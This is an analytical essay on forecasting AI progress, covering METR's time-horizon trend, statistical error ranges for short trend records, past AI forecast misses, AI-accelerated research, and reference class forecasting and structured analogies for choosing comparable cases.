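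METR's November update tried to include work that is hard to grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the exponential trend holds for tasks with checkable answers, but there is no comparable trend yet for tasks that require judgment.

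### What seven years of data allow

Farmer and Lafond's formula for the spread of forecast errors, K · √(h + h²/m), shows how little a record of this length can support. Here h is the number of years ahead, m the number of yearly changes in the data, and K the yearly volatility. METR's chart has about seven yearly changes, from 2019 to 2026. For a forecast five years ahead the spread is

K · √(5 + 25/7) ≈ 2.9K

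The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same seven changes, so a 95% range extends 2.45 spreads on either side of the central forecast, compared with 1.96 if K were known.

Suppose K is 0.5, an invented figure about twice the transistor's, but plausible because technologies that improve faster have generally been more volatile. With that value, the 95% range extends a factor of 36 in either direction. Farmer and Lafond's squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, and allowing for that raises the factor to about 160. More frequent data wouldn't narrow the range much, because the estimated trend depends only on the first and last points.

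For a trend growing tenfold a year, a factor of 36 is only about a year and a half of progress. If the trend holds, a forecaster could be badly wrong about the level and still nearly right about the date. The central forecast is stranger, because five more years of tenfold growth would turn a 40-hour horizon into 4 million hours, or 2,000 years of one person's work, and nobody could time people on a task that long.

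Some forecasters prefer to use only the faster period since 2024, which leaves about two yearly changes. The spread rises to 4.2K, and with K estimated from two numbers, the 95% range extends 12.7 spreads either way. At K = 0.5 this is a factor of several hundred billion. A range this wide means that two changes can't show what is normal for a trend, not that such an outcome could happen. Anyone who is confident about the recent pace must therefore be relying on something else, such as knowledge of what companies plan to build.

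### Scored forecasts of AI

AI forecasts that have been checked against outcomes should be better evidence than the IEA's failed forecasts of solar power, because using them doesn't require arguing that solar panels resemble AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on other tests.

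More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year that he had found reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached less than half of that. He estimated that the doubling time had been about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up somewhat but not dramatically. He was then too cautious about 2026. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up research by 15–30% that year, and METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at nearly twice its earlier rate. The two quantities aren't identical, but the gap is large.

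*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, forecast progress that was too fast on one measure and too slow on another. According to Naam, it predicted that models would by now complete tasks that take people months, whereas METR's latest figure is about a week. Zvi, however, estimates that the speed-up in AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. Critics therefore report different errors depending on which measure they prefer.

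Past forecasting errors on AI are much better evidence than those on solar for predicting near-term scores on mathematics and coding. They support adding something to a cautious forecast of the next such score. But the tournament participants who underestimated the same Olympiad result amount to little more than one surprise, just as the 163 wind specialists did. Forecasters who were too low in 2022 have also had four years to overcorrect, which may be part of why forecasts since then have missed in both directions, some too high and others too low. None of these forecasts concerned the kind of judgment on which METR found models weak, so they provide little help in predicting when AI will be able to do most of what people can.

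### Feedback from AI research, and the limits on it

The argument for putting AI in its own reference class is that AI can help build better AI, whereas refined sugar could not improve sugar refineries. METR published the most direct evidence so far in November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to its report, as quoted by Zvi, scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration by October 2026, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation does not. It saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

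Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and he notes that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's in-house version of the same index gives a far smaller change. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year from late 2024. METR's figure is 90%, though the periods and the models differ.

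This kind of feedback also occurs outside AI. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and transistor costs kept falling at a fairly steady rate throughout. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density on its trend still took a huge increase in the number of researchers. If AI research gets harder in the same way, AI systems may supply the extra effort needed to sustain a steady exponential without speeding it up. Progress would accelerate only if AI's help grew faster than the difficulty of the research. METR's figure suggests that this has happened at one company for one year.

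AI's help with AI research is still uneven. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If people must do the remaining steps, those steps will limit how fast the research goes.

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the cost to almost $800,000 per researcher per day, so usage will have to slow even if the agents keep improving. Electricity and data centres take years to build, and Alexander lists whether researchers can keep inventing substitutes for scarce training data among the real unknowns. He says people who model these inputs think companies can keep scaling at the current rate for a few more years.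 A limit on money or power would end the trend for much the same reason that aircraft stopped getting faster, and a forecaster would see it coming in company budgets and grid connections sooner than in a chart of time horizons.

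## How can reference cases be chosen fairly?

People mostly pick reference cases after learning how they ended. To avoid the bias this causes, they would have to fix the rules for choosing cases before looking at any outcomes. For technology trends, five rules would do most of the work:

1. Write down the class and the condition for entering it. "Every energy technology with ten years of cost data" is a usable condition, but "technologies like solar power" leaves the choice to memory.
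2. Admit each case on the date it met the condition, using only what people knew then. A trend that had run for seven years by 1970 enters in 1970, whatever happened in 1971.
3. Keep the cases that never improved, and those that improved and then got worse.
4. Count a forecaster who repeats the same error every year as one case.
5. Report how all the cases turned out, as a range or as shares.

Suppose someone cites solar power to show that energy technologies keep getting cheaper. Of the ten energy technologies Farmer and Lafond started with, only four clearly got cheaper, and two got more expensive. Even this count only partly follows the rules, because it is based on each technology's whole record.

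Counting a forecaster's repeated errors as one error matters most for charts. The solar and birth-rate charts in Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten show many failed forecasts from only two forecasters.

### Reference class forecasting

Planners of large projects already use a similar method. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in 1979, and Kahneman later developed it with Dan Lovallo. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's experience. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average.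 The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

The expert knew all this when he made his first estimate, but had not thought to use it. Reference class forecasting makes forecasters use such information in three steps. First, they choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. Next, they work out the distribution of outcomes in that class. Then they place the new project in the distribution, and move it away from the middle only if they have evidence that it differs from the others.

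In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began to require this for projects seeking its funding. Its class for roads had 172 completed projects. Half had overrun their budgets by 15% or less, and 80% had overrun by 32% or less. A planner with a £100 million estimate who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore had to ask for £132 million. The first project to use the figures was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, calculated that the project needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

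The evidence for reference class forecasting is fairly good for construction and similar projects. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the usual forecasting methods on real projects and found that it did best for both cost and time. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, reviews other favourable tests, including one on 420 building projects in Turkey. It concludes that the method beats others only if the past projects are similar, the projects are large enough and the class has enough of them (20 to 30 is workable). It also recommends combining the method with a detailed estimate of the project itself. The firm holds Flyvbjerg's database, so it has an interest in the method's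 success.

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of a budgeting process that used reference class forecasting, argues that bias is an unavoidable part of producing a cost estimate and that trying to counteract it outright is futile. Flyvbjerg himself gives two warnings that apply to AI. He warns that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

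Flyvbjerg and Bester also caution that their data on 2,062 public investments contain only projects that governments approved, and governments tend to approve projects that look good on paper. Suppose 100 roads would each cost £100 million, and honest planners estimate each cost with random errors that have a standard deviation of £15 million. If a government builds only the roads with estimates below £100 million, those estimates will average about £88 million. The roads will cost about 14% more than planned, although none of the planners was optimistic.

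This bias does harm when someone applies the figure to a proposal that nobody has selected yet, but not when the new road has passed the same kind of approval, because its estimate is then likely to be too low for the same reason. Past cases should therefore have been through the same selection as the case being forecast. People are asking about AI because it has improved very quickly, so the comparable cases are trends that had also been improving very quickly at some past date.

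### Structured analogies

When there are too few similar cases for statistics, experts can still use analogies systematically. Without a system, people tend to find one analogy that supports their view and stop. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its staff relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and looked no further. Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

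*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposes a more careful way to forecast from analogies. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates their similarity to the situation from 0 to 10, and matches each analogy's outcome to a list of possible outcomes. The administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

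They tested it on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes for the experts to choose from. The percentages are averages across the eight conflicts.

| How the forecast was made | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
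| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The fixed rule seems to have helped. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, 25% of their forecasts were correct, compared with 45% of the forecasts the rule produced from the same analogies. Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues made the structured forecasts more accurate. The version published in 2007 gives the same main figures.

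The study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60% comes from just 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the methods at random. They asked some experts for analogies, and when those experts couldn't think of any, they counted the forecasts as unaided. This could have made the analogy method look better by leaving it with the more knowledgeable experts, but it probably didn't matter much. Moving those 44 forecasts back would lower the method's accuracy to roughly 42% and the unaided accuracy to roughly 31%, still a gap of about 11 points.

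For technology trends, the list of cases is the weak point, because experts recall analogies from memory and will often name solar power and aircraft but hardly ever sorbitol. They also know how each trend ended when they rate its similarity to AI, and someone who expects AI to stall may well find aircraft more similar than solar power. An administrator could reduce both problems by drawing the cases from a database and asking experts to rate similarity using only a description of each technology at its date of entry. I know of no test of this version.

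### One case, many classes

Even a fair procedure leaves open which class to use, and different classes give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a 40-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, runners and 40-year-olds, which have different death rates. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. On his view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the chance that this trend stops" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that it is a trend of such a kind". He concedes that this account of what probabilities are doesn't tell anyone which condition to use.

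Choosing reference cases fairly is hard even for tunnels. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, the median cost overrun is 20% for 117 bridges and tunnels around the world and 51% for the six in the UK. A British planner with a £100 million tunnel could therefore defend a middle estimate of £120 million or £151 million. The British projects are more similar to the planned tunnel, but six are too few to support much of a conclusion. Adding data doesn't settle the choice either, since the median overrun for rail was 40% in the 2004 class of 46 projects and 19% in the 2020 class of 355.

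The choice is much wider for AI. Suppose a trend has run for seven years, as METR's time horizon has, and we want to estimate the chance that its average pace over the next seven years will be less than half its past pace. The table shows rough estimates from three reference classes.

| Class | Basis | Chance of less than half the past pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Chip density, transistor cost and clock speed: two stops in about 130 years of progress | 5% |
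| Speed, size and similar records | AI Impacts' examples: 18 stops in about 460 years of progress | 13% |
| Technologies with cost data | Farmer and Lafond's error formula, for a product whose cost has fallen 10% a year | 18–26% |

For hardware and records, I assumed that progress keeps its old pace until it stops and then doesn't restart within the seven years. The average pace is then below half only if the stop comes in the first three and a half years, so the chance is

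1 − e^(−3.5 × stops / years of progress)

For cost data, the formula K · √(h + h²/m) gives a spread of about 0.36 in the logarithm of cost when h and m are both 7 and K is the typical volatility for that rate of improvement. Seven years at half pace would leave the logarithm of cost 0.35 above the forecast, or about one spread. The higher figure of 26% allows for squared errors twice as large as the formula predicts.

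The cost data give the highest chance partly because the formula includes ordinary noise and the uncertainty in estimating a pace from seven yearly changes, while a count of stops ignores partial slowdowns. The hardware figure is the least trustworthy. It comes from three famous trends that all describe the same chips, and adding iPod storage would raise it to 7 or 8%.

Better data would remove only some of these differences. AI fits several classes, because it runs on computer hardware, companies sell it as a product, and its progress is often a record on some test. The best reason to prefer one class would be that the same things limit its progress and AI's, such as money, electricity or lack of demand. But nobody knows which of these will limit AI first, and every added condition leaves fewer cases. Until someone settles this, it is more honest to report the range of 5% to 26% than to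 pick one row.

### How much weight to give the trend

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about how much to rely on past trends. Alexander would use the Lindy rule only where nobody understands the process. He challenges anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they are modelling the process, he asks whether they have calculated things like the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and where they think existing models went wrong. If they are treating AI as a black box, he asks why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

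This is a good challenge to people whose only argument is that all exponentials end. But it leaves out an option between having a full model and knowing nothing, which is to look at how comparable trends turned out. The challenge applies equally to someone who is confident that AI *will* reach that level.

Lizka trusts models of the process less, because she thinks they overrate the obstacles and that the known drivers of a trend often depend on something vaguer, such as strong incentives to find another way forward. Gregory Lewis replies that his guess is that the right starting assumption weakly favours an early slowdown, with many exceptions and big misses. He notes that growth usually meets practical limits long before physical ones. For example, nobody buys several Netflix subscriptions. In most cases he would give more weight to evidence about the causes, but he isn't sure that AI is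 such a case.

The statistics of combining forecasts help to show what they disagree about. Suppose that a model of the process and an extrapolation are both right on average, and that their errors are independent, with variances σ_P² for the process model and σ_E² for the extrapolation. The combination with the smallest expected error gives the process model a weight of

σ_E² / (σ_P² + σ_E²)

If process models typically miss the date of a slowdown by a factor of two and extrapolations by a factor of three, the calculation in logarithms gives the process model a weight of about 0.72. Alexander's position amounts to saying that σ_P, the process model's typical error, is small when forecasters understand the process. Lizka's is that process models predict slowdowns too early on average, while Lewis suspects that extrapolations predict them too late. All three claims are about the track records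 of these methods, which nobody in the debate has produced.

To support his view, Alexander would need a list of limits that people predicted from the causes of a trend, including the predictions that came true. Hubbert's forecast that American oil production would peak in 1970 would count as a success, at least for several decades, and the physicists' 30-kelvin limit on superconductors would count as a failure. The air speed record would belong on the list only if someone had predicted at the time that it would stop rising.

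To support her view, Lizka would need dated claims that a particular bottleneck was about to end a trend, and a count of how often the trend continued anyway. The trend is hard to define, because she writes about the thing people cared about, whether or not they were measuring it. If she can choose that thing afterwards, almost no case could count against her view. Processors that stalled on clock speed, for example, still improved on density. Whoever compiles the claims would have to fix the measure as of the date of each one.

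Lewis's view is the easiest to test. Under the Lindy rule, a third of trends should end before their age increases by half, which is within three and a half years for a seven-year-old trend. If he is right, clearly more than a third of the trends that met some entry condition should have slowed by then. The rough test on AI Impacts' 16 cases is weak evidence against him, since slightly fewer trends stopped early than the rule predicts. A proper test requires a class of trends that was defined before anyone looked at the outcomes.
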